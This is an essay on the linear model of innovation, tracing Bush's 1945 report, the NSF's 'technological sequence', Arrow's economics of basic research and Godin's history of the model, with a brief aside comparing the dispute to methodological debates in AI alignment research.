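# The linear model of innovation and what historians say against it

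## What the linear model says

The linear model of innovation is the view that new technology develops in one direction, from basic research to applied research, then to development, and finally to products that firms make and people use. People have mostly used the model to argue about funding, since anyone who accepts it has a reason to pay for basic research. Writers usually trace it to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime science office and in 1945 sent the president a report called *Science, The Endless Frontier*. For example, *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026), a paper on biotechnology, says that Bush is often credited with the first theory of how science and technology relate. Historians and economists dispute both the attribution and the model's accuracy, and some doubt that anybody ever believed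 it.

### From research to use

The standard definitions of the research stages come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook on measuring research and development spending published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Basic research* is work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view. *Applied research* is also original investigation, but it has a specific practical aim. *Development*, short for "experimental development", uses research and practical experience to make new products or processes, or to improve existing ones.

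One of the OECD's examples illustrates basic research, applied research and development using polymer chemistry. Studying a class of polymerisation reactions under various conditions is basic research. Adjusting one of those reactions to yield a polymer with certain mechanical properties is applied research. Development is scaling the process up from the laboratory and finding out how best to produce the polymer and things made from it.

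Under these definitions, basic and applied research differ in the expected use of the results and need not differ in content. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, and a survey could correctly count one as basic and the other as applied. The OECD also has an intermediate category, "oriented basic research", for work that has a broad goal, such as saving energy, but no specific intended use. It admits that organisations rarely separate the types cleanly.

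The word *innovation* can mean either the whole process or a step near the end of it. In the narrower sense, a firm innovates when it puts a new or much improved product on the market, or finds a better way of getting products there. Invention alone is not enough. Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) gives the example of Thomas Edison's first invention, a machine that tallied votes in Congress almost instantly. It never became an innovation; several congressmen told Edison it was the last thing they wanted.

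*Diffusion*, the spread of a new product or process among its users, can also fail. In *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) describes the Oxtrike, an improved cycle-rickshaw. Stuart Wilson, an Oxford engineer, designed it so that small workshops in poor countries could make it easily. It did not spread far, partly because people suspected such "intermediate" technologies of being second-rate.

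The full chain from research to diffusion joins two sequences with different origins. In *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (2013), Benoît Godin, a historian of the concept of innovation, traces the first sequence, from basic research to development, to management and economics, where people wanted to know how inventions arise. He traces the second, from invention to diffusion, to anthropology. Late nineteenth-century anthropologists had noticed similar tools and customs in societies far apart, and they argued over whether each society had invented them independently or whether they had spread from one place. Anthropologists eventually compromised by putting the two in order, with invention first and diffusion after it.

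### What the model rules out

The linear model has no feedback. Kline, an engineer, and Rosenberg, an economic historian, compare it to a one-way street. In the model, designers get no correction from tests, sales figures or users, and scientists get no new problems from engineers. In practice, both kinds of feedback occur constantly. Boeing's 707 beat its rival, the Douglas DC-8, in part because Boeing quickly corrected early misjudgements about the size and range that airlines needed. Edison despised mathematicians but had to pay one to analyse the parallel circuit for his electric lighting system. To analyse the flow of air over wings, Ludwig Prandtl had to invent a method that later grew into a branch of mathematics, asymptotic perturbation theory. *Innovation is not linear* (2020), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, adds a larger example. Physicists created thermodynamics partly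 to explain steam engines, which inventors had built in the century before.

The model also excludes innovations that begin in the workshop or with their users. Containerisation, the shipping of goods in standard steel boxes, needed only simple changes to ships and dockside equipment, and the main obstacle was the unions. Kline and Rosenberg rank it among the largest productivity gains in transport since the Second World War. Edgerton considers such cases normal. People flew before there was aeronautical engineering and took photographs long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process, and most invention has happened "in the world of use", much of it under users' direct control.

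One example like these is enough to disprove the claim that every innovation starts with research. Such examples are much weaker evidence against looser versions of the model, as its defenders have complained. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) grants some of the criticisms but argues that many others rest on loose readings and unwarranted assumptions. It tries to sort the good objections from the bad, which first requires establishing what the model is supposed to assert.

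### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the linear model are often arguing about different propositions.

The *sequence claim* is about order: technologies arise as science first, then application, then product.

The *dependence claim* is that technology cannot go far without earlier basic science, whatever the order in a given case. President Truman made a very strong version of this claim in a January 1952 message to Congress, which said that "all technological development" depends on basic research (Truman Library, 1952).

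The *funding claim* is advice to pay for basic research and let scientists direct it, as the best way to get new technology. SCSP's *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), a newsletter from a US policy group, sums up the premise of Bush's report as "government funds, universities discover and industry applies". Bush also wanted the universities, not the government, to control the method and scope of the work.

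The history of vaccines fits some of these three claims better than others. The sequence claim is false for the first vaccine, against smallpox, which dates from 1796, before there was a germ theory of disease. But according to Works in Progress, nobody repeated the success with any other disease for almost ninety years, until after the germ theory had arrived, which roughly fits the dependence claim. Smallpox was also unusual in that a mild related disease, cowpox, gives immunity to it. Most diseases have no such relative, and a defender of the dependence claim would say that this is why other vaccines had to wait for the theory. The funding claim fares less well, because some of the science that later vaccines needed came from work on customers' problems. Louis Pasteur discovered the role of microbes in fermentation while trying to improve the processes of wine, beer and vinegar makers,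 and observations he made while helping silkworm growers led towards the germ theory.

The discovery of X-rays fits the funding claim much better. The economist Richard Nelson, quoted in the same essay, doubted that any group of scientists looking for a way to examine the body's inner organs would have discovered X-rays. By that argument, a funder who insists on a practical aim will miss the discoveries that matter most.

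The bicycle is a hard case for the dependence claim. Kline and Rosenberg wrote in 1986 that no acceptable analysis of the stability of a bicycle with a rider was known, and that an expert in dynamics had recently tried and failed to produce one. Bicycle makers had still improved the machine for a century. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what counts as relying on science. A bicycle needs good steel and rubber, so it relies partly on science if the metallurgy and chemistry behind those materials count. But Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber through years of experiment with very little theory, so even that reliance is open to argument.

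One can also argue for public funding of basic research without taking a view on the order of events. *Basically Trapped* (2025), an economics paper, bases its argument on spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. In its model, a successful innovation moves a product forward by a step, and basic research produces larger steps than applied research. When more of the active firms in an economy do basic research, the applied firms' steps also grow, at no cost to them. Each firm therefore prefers that another firm do the basic research, and the market supplies too little of it. This supports only half of the funding claim, because it is a reason to pay for basic research but not to let scientists choose the topics.

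Synthetic rubber supports the sequence claim but casts doubt on the funding claim. Kline and Rosenberg report that chemists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War. The product followed, as the model describes, but only decades later, because natural rubber was cheap between the wars and hardly anyone had a reason to buy the substitute. Then the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply. Governments paid for development, costs fell as manufacturers gained experience, and a stable peacetime market followed. More basic research in 1925 would not obviously have made any of this happen sooner.

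Cases of this kind lie behind an old dispute between *science push* and *demand pull*. On the push view, discoveries make new products possible and the products follow; the linear model is the standard example. On the pull view, research and development respond to the needs of users and markets. Demand pull is in a sense just as linear, but starts from the other end. According to *Pushes and Pulls* (2013), demand emerged as an explanation in the 1960s, became a set of formal models in the 1970s and 1980s, and was then absorbed into models with many factors. Kline and Rosenberg cite a tabulation of more than a thousand successful innovations, almost three-quarters of which reportedly began with a perceived market need. They still call the contest "artificial", since every need that anyone acts on leads to a new design, and every successful design changes the market. The tabulation bears only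 on the claim about sequence, because an engineer who starts from a customer's need may still draw on a hundred years of physics.

### Whether anyone held it

How widely the linear model was believed is a separate question from how accurate it is. Christopher Freeman, an economist of innovation, remarked in *The Greening of Technology and Models of Innovation* (1996) that critics had demolished the linear model more often than any other, yet it was hard to find a clear statement of it from a firm believer. He thought Bush's report came closest, and close enough that the model was not just a straw man.

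One way to hold the linear model is to state it, as the US National Science Foundation did in its second annual report. In a passage quoted by Works in Progress, the report says that the "technological sequence" runs from basic research through applied research to development, and that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". This includes both the sequence claim and the dependence claim. The agency clearly had an interest in the matter, since it existed to fund basic research. In the same period, the National Science Foundation (1952) called adequate support for basic research the cornerstone of national science policy.

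A government may also state the linear model for decades without funding research according to it. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, takes issue with a recent interview of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. By Donovan's account, the interview presented American policy as a system in which the government pays for basic research at universities and companies commercialise the results. Spending in the government's own laboratories looks different, with 74 percent going to experimental development, 16 percent to applied research and less than 10 percent to basic research. These figures show that basic research is a small part of what those laboratories do, but they are weaker evidence about what anyone believes. They leave out the universities, and building and testing an aircraft costs far more than the research behind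 it, so a sincere believer in the linear model might well spend most of the money on development too.

Finally, one can *build the model into official categories*. Any government that reports its research spending under the OECD's three headings divides the work as the linear model does, whatever its officials think about innovation. The OECD's manual warns that the order of the headings does not mean that basic research leads to applied research and then to development, and adds that development can inform basic research. The categories may still affect policy. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) argues that the divide between basic and applied research persists in institutions as well as in people's thinking, and that it has let states favour basic research in the decades after the war and applied research from the 1990s.

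Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek in *Quotation of the Day 3873*, 2022), yet Donovan was still arguing against the model in November 2026. Scholars had stopped stating it, but politicians had not, and the statistical headings were still in use.

### Who argues what

Bush made the best-known case for funding basic research first. Godin (2006) denies that the model has a single author, and argues in *The Linear model of innovation* that it developed in three steps and was then sustained by official statistics. Edgerton goes further and argues that the linear model, as its critics describe it, hardly existed outside their own writings. Kline and Rosenberg are less concerned with who believed the model than with how to replace it. They propose a chain-linked model, in which innovation starts from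 a need or a design and draws on research when existing knowledge falls short. Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, objected to the choice between understanding and use, and gave the name "use-inspired basic research" to work like Pasteur's that pursues both.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, disagree over a similar question. Some want a theory of minds or agents before anyone tries to align very capable AI. Others experiment on existing AI systems, look for failures and try to fix them. The examples of steam engines and bicycles seem to support the experimenters' approach. But an engineer whose engine failed could build another, while those who want theory first worry about an AI so capable that nobody could correct a failed first attempt.

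## The case for basic research first

Bush wrote his report in answer to a letter of 17 November 1944, in which President Franklin Roosevelt asked him four questions: how to publish what scientists had learned during the war, how to organise medical research in peacetime, what the government could do to aid research by public and private organisations, and how to find and train young people with scientific talent. Roosevelt had died by the time Bush replied, in July 1945, so the report went to Harry Truman. None of the four questions was about how technology arises, but Bush had to address that to justify a recommendation about money and who should control it.

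### Kilgore's bills

Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, had already recommended something different in a series of bills to create a national foundation for science. Kilgore thought the problem was the monopolistic behaviour of large firms, as Backhouse and Maas explain in *A Road Not Taken* (2017), a history of one of the committees that advised Bush. He wanted to spread research money across the country under a board representing different interest groups, and to make the results a national resource that no private owner could patent.

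Bush and his allies James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, agreed that the federal government should pay for science. But they objected to Kilgore's terms, which they expected to stop universities from choosing their own research and patenting the results. In 1939 the British chemist J. D. Bernal, a communist, had already asked why public money should support scientists who were outside political control. Many scientists, thinking of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, took this as a threat.

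Roosevelt's letter gave Bush a chance to propose a different kind of foundation. Its members would have no other connection with the government and represent no special interest. The government would normally get only a free licence to use, for its own purposes, patents from work it had financed. Kilgore later felt that Bush had double-crossed him, because the report helped to stall Kilgore's bills. Congress took years to agree on a law, and Truman approved the act creating the National Science Foundation only on 10 May 1950.

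### The argument of the report

In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) writes that basic research produces general knowledge, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them. Applied research supplies the complete answers. Bush therefore calls basic research "scientific capital", a fund from which practical applications "must be drawn". He says a country can draw on this fund for a while, but its industrial development "would eventually stagnate" if it neglected basic research for long.

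Bush said that most wartime research applied knowledge scientists already had. In his account, military medicine could advance so fast only because of a "large backlog" of data from earlier basic research, and many of the leaders in radar had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus. The wartime successes that gave Bush his authority were mostly applied research, but he presented them as a reason to fund basic research.

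In his boldest passage, Bush writes that new products and processes "do not appear full-grown". They rest on new principles, which scientists work out "in the purest realms of science". He adds that it is "truer than ever" that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress". Bush thought the relation had changed since the nineteenth century, when "Yankee mechanical ingenuity" could greatly improve technology by building on the discoveries of European scientists. Now Europe was in ruins, and the United States could no longer count on it for new knowledge.

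Bush says that a nation which relies on others for basic knowledge will be slow in its industrial progress, whatever its mechanical skill. He gives no example of such a nation, and nineteenth-century America fits this claim poorly, since by his own account it grew rich on other people's basic research. That history supports the view that technology depends on science, but not the view that a country's technology depends on its own science. His better point is that Europe in 1945 could supply little basic research, which was a good reason to start a programme then.

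Bush also gave figures for spending on research, in millions of dollars:

| | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 116 | 240 |
| Government | 24 | 69 |
| Colleges and universities | 20 | 31 |
| Endowed research institutes | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Industry and government did almost entirely applied research. Bush says they outspent the universities and institutes about six to one in 1930 and nearly ten to one in 1940. His own numbers give ratios of 5.6 and 8.7, so the gap widened, but by a little less than he suggests. He warns that the figures come from various sources and rest on arbitrary definitions. A bigger difficulty is that university spending also rose by half in that decade. The figures show that applied research grew faster than basic research, but not whether applied researchers were running short of basic knowledge to apply.

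Bush did not expect industry to fund enough basic research. He thought firms would gladly turn new knowledge into products because they could profit from that, but basic research was "essentially noncommercial in nature". He also argued that nobody could predict what a given investigation would yield, although it was "statistically" certain that some fraction would be very useful. He therefore asked for funding commitments of five years or more, and wanted institutions to keep control of their own research while remaining accountable for the money. He estimated the cost at about $10 million at first, rising to perhaps $50 million a year.

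Unpredictability is a good reason to fund many projects, but a less obvious reason to let scientists choose all the subjects, because a government could spread its money widely and still favour fields close to known needs. Bush's other reason for leaving the choice to scientists was that discovery comes from "the free play of free intellects", each following its own curiosity. He mostly asserts this without arguing for it.

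### What Bush did not claim

Bush never lays out basic research, applied research, development and production as successive steps in his own text. He comes closest in a passage on medicine, where he says that new treatments usually originate in basic studies and that developing them takes teamwork among medical schools, university science departments, drug companies and the government. Even there he stresses how much work development takes. He writes that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated and supported the work, which went from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the usual time.

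He also wanted the government to do more than pay for basic research. He said that applied research in both industry and government "must be vigorous". He wanted Congress to make clear that firms could deduct research costs from their income in the year they spent the money, because doubts about the tax law discouraged them. He wanted a stronger patent system with fewer of the uncertainties that weighed on small firms, but he preferred to wait for a Commerce Department study before proposing particular changes. He knew that some small firms got no benefit from basic research, and he thought a proposal for "research clinics" to help them deserved further study. His foundation would also have worked to improve the transition from research to industrial use. He is unlikely to have made these proposals if he believed that discoveries turn into products by themselves.

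Bush makes a moderate claim about technology's dependence on basic research, which is that technology would eventually stagnate if basic research stopped. He argues more plainly for funding, saying that the "simplest and most effective way" for the government to strengthen industrial research is to support basic research and train scientists. This ranks the government's options but leaves open how much firms contribute by other means.

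The sequence claim is harder to attribute to Bush. The shipping container would be a counterexample to the idea that every new product rests on new principles from pure science. But Bush does not describe the order of events in an innovation, and his proposals assume that discoveries need a good deal of help to get from the laboratory to the market.

### The Bowman committee

Four committees helped Bush. Isaiah Bowman, a geographer at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the one that took up Roosevelt's question about aid to research. The staff who prepared its materials included two MIT economists, Rupert Maclaurin and Paul Samuelson, and two historians of science, Henry Guerlac and I. Bernard Cohen. Backhouse and Maas, working largely from Guerlac's papers, found that everybody wanted more support for basic research but disagreed about where it should happen and who should direct it. Some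 accounts of Bush, by contrast, treat his committees as groups of friends who already agreed with him.

Samuelson and Guerlac both worked at the Radiation Laboratory, a wartime radar research centre at MIT that belonged to Bush's science office. Samuelson thought the laboratory proved that organised science worked better than grants to universities. In an unsigned *New Republic* editorial in January 1945, he wrote that science was "too important to be left to scientists". He said that letting the National Academy of Sciences pick the members of a research board would be like letting the carpenters' union elect the board that plans public works.

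Guerlac reached a similar position by studying history. In his doctoral thesis on France before the Revolution, he found that scientists had worked willingly on large state-planned projects, many of them military. He called Conant's and Compton's ideas of history "false" in his private notes. Cohen, who had studied in a programme that Conant supported, held that real breakthroughs come when scientists do not have to think about applications.

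Most of the committee was closer to Cohen. Members worried about "the encroaching federal octopus" and said that scientists would not tolerate in peacetime conditions they had accepted in war. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, disagreed. He said that at least 75 percent of the 600 people at the Radiation Laboratory would like to stay on in a similar setting. This was his own estimate, and it is not clear what it shows about planning. Rabi said these scientists had learned the value of adequate money and of working together, and they could have had both without anyone choosing their research problems for them.

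The committee's definitions settled part of the dispute in advance. The committee separated "pure" from "applied" research, defined pure research as including the freedom to follow one's own interests, and called the university its natural home. Fundamental work in an industrial laboratory therefore counted as applied. (The committee later added "background" research, such as geological maps and weather records.) In the staff's figures, spending on pure research fell from a fifth of spending on applied research before the war to a projected seventh in 1947. The committee concluded that applied research drives out pure research. Backhouse and Maas point out that it could also have concluded that industry and government were doing the fundamental work themselves.

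A draft text on pure research mentioned Louis Pasteur as a scientist whose unfamiliar ideas had met strong resistance. Guerlac put a question mark in the margin, but the text stayed the same. The question mark was fair, because so much of Pasteur's work began with customers' problems.

Maclaurin's subcommittee described a chain of stages from the discovery of scientific principles through invention, development and testing to a new product. It also called pure research the "pacemaker" of technological progress. Bush's own text uses the pacemaker metaphor but does not include the chain of stages.

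The committee recommended a board that would give "financial support without control". About half the members, Bowman among them, would not have signed without a last-minute statement of "social philosophy" that set out the dangers of federal control. So the committee advised leaving research to the scientists partly to get its conservative members to accept federal money at all.

### The "technological sequence"

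The National Science Foundation's *Development of National Science Policy* (1952), a chapter of the agency's second annual report, sets out the model in full. It defines each stage of what it calls the technological sequence. Basic research "enlarges the realm of the possible". Applied research turns the possible into the actual. Development is the "systematic adaptation of research findings" into useful things, and leads to production. The agency then says that "from these definitions it is clear" that each stage depends on the one before.

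The agency's conclusion that development depends on research follows from its definitions, but only because the agency wrote it into them. If development means adapting research findings, it can't happen without research. The agency has no name for the work of an engineer who improves a machine by trial and error, although it does mention "aimless trial-and-error methods" as a waste that basic research prevents. Whether technology in fact depends on earlier science is a historical question that definitions can't settle.

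The agency's practical advice is also stronger than Bush's. It says development should follow "only upon an adequate foundation" of basic and applied research, and that without one, technical progress would shrink to small refinements of obsolete equipment. It claims that each dollar spent on basic research saves tens of dollars in development, but gives no calculation. For support, it slightly misquotes Bush's line about the pacemaker.

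Parts of the same report do not fit the sequence well. The agency admits that Americans had historically put their effort into the stages in reverse order, and it attributes the country's industrial and military position to skill in putting science to practical use. It also describes some basic research as urgent for practical reasons. Research on high-temperature materials and chemistry, for example, mattered for jet engines and rockets. In such cases, engineers' problems came first and helped determine what scientists studied.

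In the foreword to the National Science Foundation (1952) report, Chester Barnard, who chaired the agency's board, makes a larger concession. He writes that until fairly recently, one could not generally expect practical results from science, except on very specific problems and "quite sporadically", and that this was still true in many branches of science. He argues for funding on the grounds that science and society had lately reached a stage where a growing pool of knowledge would pay for itself. This version of the dependence claim is more careful because it does not cover steam engines or other early inventions.

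The agency also needed money. In the year to June 1952, it made 96 research grants worth $1.07 million. The law capped its budget at $15 million a year, while federal spending on research and development was about $2 billion. A budget plea is weak evidence of how the agency's staff thought innovation worked.

### Why firms pay for too little of it

Bush had said that basic research was noncommercial without explaining why. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained it. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Nelson pointed out that basic research often proves useful in areas the researchers didn't expect, so a firm that makes one kind of product can seldom use what it finds. Nelson cited DuPont as an exception. It let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in view, and his group noticed that one of the materials could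 be pulled into threads, which led to nylon. Unlike most firms, DuPont sold so many chemical products that it could expect to profit from almost any discovery in the field.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the more general argument that research produces information, which competitive markets handle badly for three reasons.

One problem is risk. Nobody can know in advance what a research project will find, so cautious firms will do too little research. Firms can ordinarily insure against bad luck, but insurance against failed research would weaken the incentive to succeed. A very large company can run many projects and let the successes pay for the failures, but Arrow calls this an imperfect solution.

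Information is also hard to own. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it without paying. Anyone who does buy it can pass it on at little cost. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagines a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists heat. No patent law could let the researcher collect the discovery's full value, because that would mean charging everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, any inventor whom the discovery prompts to test similar metals, and everyone who benefits from those tests.

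Lastly, information does not wear out. Once it exists, another firm can use it at almost no extra cost, so the efficient price is close to zero. But at a price of zero, nobody earns anything by producing it. If an inventor manages to charge for it, some people who could have used the information will go without.

Suppose that a study of why alloys resist heat would cost $10 million. The firm considering whether to fund it would gain $3 million from the results. Three other firms would gain $7 million each, and six more would gain $1 million each. The total benefit would be 3 + 21 + 6 = $30 million, which is $20 million more than the study costs. But the firm would lose $7 million by paying for it, so it declines.

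The same firm might also consider an applied project, again costing $10 million, to adjust one alloy to suit its own furnaces. This would bring the firm $12 million and everyone else $2 million. The firm would go ahead because it would make a profit of $2 million, although the project would be worth only $4 million to society after costs, a fifth as much as the project it turned down.

In general, if a project costs *C* and brings total benefits *B*, of which the firm can capture a fraction *s*, the firm will pay for it only when *sB* > *C*, even though society gains whenever *B* > *C*. For the alloy study, *s* is one tenth, so the firm would pay only if the total benefits exceeded $100 million.

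With a perfect patent, the firm would do the study and would earn the most by charging just under $7 million for a licence. The three firms with the most to gain would buy one, and the firm would come out about $14 million ahead. The other six would not buy, so $6 million of benefit would be lost, even though letting them use the results would have cost nothing. If the government paid for the study and published it, all ten firms could use it and the net gain would be the full $20 million. This assumes that officials could recognise a good study and that raising the money in taxes did no harm.

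Arrow thought firms would underinvest most in basic research. Its results are used only in further research, so their value is the hardest to predict and the hardest to charge for. A firm could profit from the results mainly by keeping them from others, which would slow invention elsewhere. He concluded that the government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, would have to pay for some research.

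This argument for public funding does not require the sequence claim. The alloy study might have begun because a furnace kept cracking, and the calculation would be the same. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey from the same year, Nelson (1959) says that inventors respond strongly to opportunities for profit, and that the state of science matters because it affects what an invention costs. Someone who thinks that nearly all innovation starts from demand can still accept the argument in full. The argument also doesn't need the full dependence claim, only that basic knowledge sometimes makes an invention cheaper or better for people who did not pay for the research.

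Arrow's argument is much less helpful for deciding who should choose the research. Arrow says that at the start of an inquiry, when nobody knows which approach is best, it is better to try a wide variety and drop the less promising ones later. This counts against a planner who commits everything to one approach. But Arrow also wants every decision along the way to draw on all the available information, which requires open publication and perhaps some coordination. Samuelson could have accepted that as easily as Conant.

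The argument also works against Bush in one respect. If knowledge is so easy to share, a country can wait for other countries to produce it, just as a firm can wait for other firms. Nineteenth-century America did roughly that. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal later argued that a firm has to do its own research to understand and use what others have found. If this is also true of countries, it partly answers the objection, because a nation with little science would be slow to benefit from foreign discoveries, as Bush said. Their argument also implies that firms have more reason to do research than Arrow's account suggests.

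*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews the views of Terence Kealey, who rejects the case for public funding of science altogether. He holds that without government involvement a country will develop whatever science its technology needs, and that state funding after the Second World War hindered this. Rich countries do spend a larger share of their income on research, but in his view this is partly because they can afford to, and the spending does not make them richer. Theory alone cannot refute him, because Arrow's argument gives a reason to expect private firms to do too little basic research but does not show how large the shortfall is. Arrow thought that a government could probably do no better than estimate the returns on past research and adjust its spending to match.

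## Godin on how the model was assembled

American scientists and industrialists had been saying for decades before Bush that useful technology flows from pure science. In his 2006 paper, Godin credits each of the three steps in the linear model's growth to a different group. Scientists began the model before 1945 by presenting applied research as an outgrowth of basic research. Industrialists and business scholars added development between the mid-1930s and about 1960, and economists added production and diffusion from the 1950s onwards.

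### Pure science as the source

In 1883 Henry Rowland, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, gave an address called "A Plea for Pure Science". He complained that Americans called telegraphs and electric lights science, and he scolded professors who neglected pure research for applied work. He said a country must have the science itself to have its applications. He used China as a warning, arguing that the Chinese had used gunpowder for centuries but had failed to develop chemistry because they never asked why it exploded.

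This is crude history. Gunpowder came before any chemistry that could explain it, so it is a counterexample to the sequence claim, but Rowland was making only the dependence claim.

*Construing "Technology" as "Applied Science"* (1995), by the historian Ronald Kline (not the Stephen Kline of the chain-linked model), traces the public rhetoric of American scientists and engineers from 1880 to 1945. According to *The End of the Line*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology that draws on Kline's study, leading engineering societies themselves argued loudly in the 1920s and 1930s for a doctrine that made engineers depend on physicists. They warned that "applied science itself will dry up unless we maintain sources of pure science".

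The ambiguity of "applied science" probably helped. The phrase could mean results engineers borrowed from physicists, or knowledge engineers worked out themselves by scientific methods. An engineer could use it in the second sense and gain some of the prestige of science, while a physicist who took it in the first sense had no reason to object.

Around the First World War, people began to talk about basic and applied research as well as pure and applied science. Godin and Schauz (2016), in *The Changing Identity of Research*, point out that the older terms refer to knowledge and the newer ones to an activity, and that the newer ones appeared as research spread beyond universities. In 1906 James McKeen Cattell, editor of *Science*, published a directory of 4,000 American researchers that included no one from industry. By 1917 Charles Skinner of Westinghouse was describing universities, firms,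 government and private foundations as four branches of research. The new terms made counting easier, because a government can add up the money and people that go into an activity but cannot add up knowledge.

Industrialists often shared the scientists' faith in fundamental work but disagreed with them about where it should be done. Kenneth Mees, who ran Eastman Kodak's research laboratory, wrote in 1914 that the world would have to look to industrial laboratories for progress in all branches of science. He wanted those laboratories to work mainly on the fundamental theory of their subjects, because almost any kind of physics or chemistry might prove useful. The Bowman committee would have counted such work as applied.

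### Holland's research cycle

The National Academy of Sciences set up the National Research Council in 1916 to bring scientists into the war effort. After the war, the Council tried to persuade American firms to open laboratories. Maurice Holland, who directed its division of engineering and industrial research, published a "research cycle" in 1928. In *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, Godin (2009) regards this cycle as the first version of the linear model. It has seven steps: pure research, applied research, invention, industrial research (by which Holland meant development), industrial application, standardisation and mass production. Despite its name, the cycle doesn't lead from mass production back to research.

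To convince executives that research would pay, Holland argued that it shortens the "time lag" between a scientific discovery and mass production. As evidence, he cited the histories of five modern industries, which he said closely followed the cycle. He contrasted them with older industries such as textiles, whose technology he thought had barely changed since the days of King Tut.

Radio fits the cycle well. In Holland's sequence, James Clerk Maxwell developed the theory, Heinrich Hertz produced the waves, and Guglielmo Marconi turned them into a business.

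Electricity fits the linear model only because of the labels Holland chose. He listed Alessandro Volta as the discoverer of current electricity, William Sturgeon as the man who applied Volta's results to an electromagnet in 1825, and Michael Faraday as the inventor of the dynamo in 1831. But in 1831 Faraday was doing basic research into how magnetism could produce a current, and he used an electromagnet to do it. So the application came before Faraday's discovery and helped make it possible.

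The car fits the model worst, because Holland's sequence for it includes no scientist and no discovery in pure science. The sequence starts with George Selden, a patent lawyer and inventor, in 1895, continues with the Duryea brothers and Ransom Olds in 1900, and reaches Henry Ford in 1903. Yet Holland also wrote that no other human product had become so important to industry in so few years.

Holland's other evidence is also weak. He pointed out that the leading companies on the New York Stock Exchange were known for their research, but successful companies can also more easily afford laboratories. In 1933 he and a colleague reported on a survey of research spending in the Depression, to which only 231 of 1,600 corporations had replied. The replies showed a decline, but he concluded that firms had kept their spending remarkably high.

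Mees had a better basis for a sequence in the way a large firm organises its work. In 1920 he described a scientific department that studies a new product on the laboratory scale, then hands it to a development department, which runs as a small factory until the product is ready for full-scale manufacture. This reasonably describes how work can move through a company like Kodak. It is much weaker evidence about technology in general, because it leaves out whatever people invent outside such companies and most of how the firm decided what to study.

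Holland and Mees also used the sequence to support a different policy from that of Bush, who wanted Congress to pay for research. Holland was asking firms to pay for it. Mees was sceptical of government support for industrial research because he thought it generally turned into control. Bush chaired Holland's division from 1936 to 1940, so he had probably met Holland's version of the argument before he made his own.

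### From the laboratory to the economy

In 1941 the National Research Council produced another study of industrial research, nearly 400 pages long. In its first chapter Raymond Stevens, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, described five stages by which research enters industry. He divided development into bench research and a pilot plant, but admitted that people disagreed widely about where research began and where commercial development took over.

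Rupert Maclaurin, the MIT economist whose subcommittee had drafted a chain of stages for Bush, turned lists of this kind into a theory. Joseph Schumpeter had already introduced innovation into economic theory, and Maclaurin divided it into steps that economists could study separately. He spent years on the history of the radio industry, and Godin considers his work more systematic and better documented than Holland's. In a 1953 article, Maclaurin argued that economic growth depends on a society's readiness to do five things, listed in the last column below.

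| Holland, 1928 | Stevens, 1941 | Maclaurin, 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure science research | Pure science research | Develop pure science |
| Applied research | Applied research | Invent |
| Invention | Test-tube or bench research | Innovate |
| Industrial research (development) | Pilot plant | Finance innovation |
| Industrial application | Production | Accept innovation |
| Standardisation | | |
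| Mass production | | |

Maclaurin's list goes beyond the factory to investors and customers. Economists had good reason to study adoption, since an invention does little for growth until many firms or households use it. In 1961, for example, Edwin Mansfield published a study of how quickly twelve innovations had spread among firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railways.

Holland's 1928 list doesn't fit Godin's three steps well. It already included development and mass production, some years before business scholars and economists add them in Godin's account. The groups also overlapped, since Mees was both an industrialist and a chemist. The claim that the model had many authors still holds, but the idea that three communities each added a part in turn looks too tidy. Diffusion is the only part that clearly came after Holland, and even that had an earlier history elsewhere.

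### Godin's revisions

In his 2013 paper, Godin traced the sequence from invention to diffusion back to a dispute among anthropologists. A 1927 book, *Culture: The Diffusion Controversy*, collected essays from both sides. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith held that civilisation had spread from a single centre, Egypt. Bronisław Malinowski replied that inventions often happen independently, and that mere diffusion "never takes place", because people who adopt a foreign tool or custom always adapt it. This is a good objection to the sequence as well as to Smith, because if people partly reinvent whatever they adopt, invention continues during diffusion.

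Godin and Désirée Schauz describe how the word "research" came to cover work in industry and government, and later development as well, while people increasingly reserved it for organised laboratories and left out independent inventors. Writers on innovation eventually treated research as only one step towards a marketable product, and often an unnecessary one. The longer versions of the linear model were therefore less flattering to scientists than Rowland's. In a model with only science and its applications, science explained nearly everything, but once writers added finance and customers, a country could have excellent science and still fail for some other reason.

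In *Models of Innovation* (2017), Godin covers the period from the early twentieth century to the late 1980s and gives anthropologists, industrialists and practitioners a larger place than the usual history. He argues that people call so many different things models because the word sounds scientific and helps ideas spread between scholars and policymakers. Holland had offered a "cycle" and Maclaurin a theory, and "the linear model" is partly a later name for what they and others had written.

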